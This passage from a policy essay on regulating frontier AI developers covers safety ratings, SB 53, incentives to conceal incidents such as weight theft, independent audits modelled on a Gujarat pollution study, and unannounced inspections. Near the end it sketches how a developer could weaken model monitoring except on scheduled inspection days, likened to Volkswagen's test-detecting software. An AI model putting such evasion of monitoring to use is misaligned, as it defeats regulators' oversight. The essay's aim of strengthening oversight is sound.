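But a grade with legal consequences would also give executives a reason to pay for real safety work. A company that wants to pass outside tests has to strengthen its safeguards, and a safety team can argue for a larger budget if a better grade would save the company money. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and said that more than half the companies now answer it. Tegmark has an interest in the survey's success, and a completed questionnaire is weak evidence of safer models, but the response rate does suggest that companies care about the grade even when it carries no legal duties.

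The law can also penalize empty promises. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and allows fines when they don't. A company that copied an impressive commitment would have to carry it out. On its own, this rule encourages companies to promise as little as the law allows. A safety rating rewards stronger promises, so the rule and the rating work better together than alone.

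### No credit for exceeding the rules

A ranking by damage alone can't be gamed in these ways, because a flattering safety grade doesn't change a developer's rank. But it also doesn't reward developers for being safer than the rules require.

This is a bigger drawback for AI developers than for banks. A capital requirement is a number that a bank either meets or doesn't. But a company can meet a duty to test a model before release with either a cursory test or a thorough one, and the best methods change within months. Fear of lawsuits and of losing customers gives companies some reason to do more, but not enough where most of the harm would fall on people who can't sue or switch supplier.

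The regulator could raise the minimum duties whenever one company shows that something better is practical. The leading company might then hesitate to improve, because its voluntary measures would become mandatory. But it might also welcome the higher minimum, since its competitors would have to spend money to catch up. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how far ahead the leader is.

When damage and likelihood are scored separately, a good safety assessment only spares a company extra inspections. This is a smaller reward than a combined ranking offers, so companies have less to gain by cheating. The Financial Services Authority's "regulatory dividend", which earned RBS lighter supervision, shows the danger of offering a larger reward.

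Two scores still give a company a reason to hide bad news. Suppose a developer that reports a theft of model weights faces an inspection and repairs that cost it €20 million, while one that hides the theft has a one-in-five chance of being caught. If a developer that is caught pays the same €20 million plus a fine, hiding the theft costs less on average unless the fine is at least €80 million. The regulator can encourage reporting by raising the fine, by protecting whistleblowers so that discovery is more likely, or by charging companies less for problems they report themselves.

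### Checking practice instead of documents

An auditor can check much of what a company promises in its framework. Minutes show whether a risk committee met and whether it ever delayed a release. Access logs show how many employees can copy a model's weights. But an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a way to make pollution audits more truthful. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution.

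An AI regulator could copy all three changes and pay for the audits with a levy on developers. The changes might work less well for AI, because smoke from a chimney is easier to measure than the quality of a test for dangerous abilities. There are also few qualified AI auditors, and many may hope to work for the companies they examine, a conflict of interest that random assignment does not remove.

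Unannounced checks make it harder for developers to strengthen safeguards only for inspections, just as daily averages make it harder for banks to shrink their balance sheets only for reporting dates. If a developer weakened its monitoring on 30% of days to save computing power but restored it for a scheduled annual inspection, the inspector would find nothing wrong. Three unannounced visits on random days would have a 66% chance of catching the weakness at least once (1 − 0.7³). Volkswagen's cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then, and European regulators later added tests on the road. Inspectors could likewise try to misuse an AI model through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer which ones.

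The regulator could publish its criteria but keep the specific tests secret. Companies would then know what to work on, but could not prepare only for the tests.

Unlike the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, a public body could do all this with legal powers to demand internal documents, question staff under oath and punish false answers. It would also be easier for ministers to influence, as the light supervision of British banks before 2008 showed. Outside raters should therefore keep publishing their own grades. If the public body assessed a company well and outside raters gave it an F, legislators could ask the public body to explain the difference.
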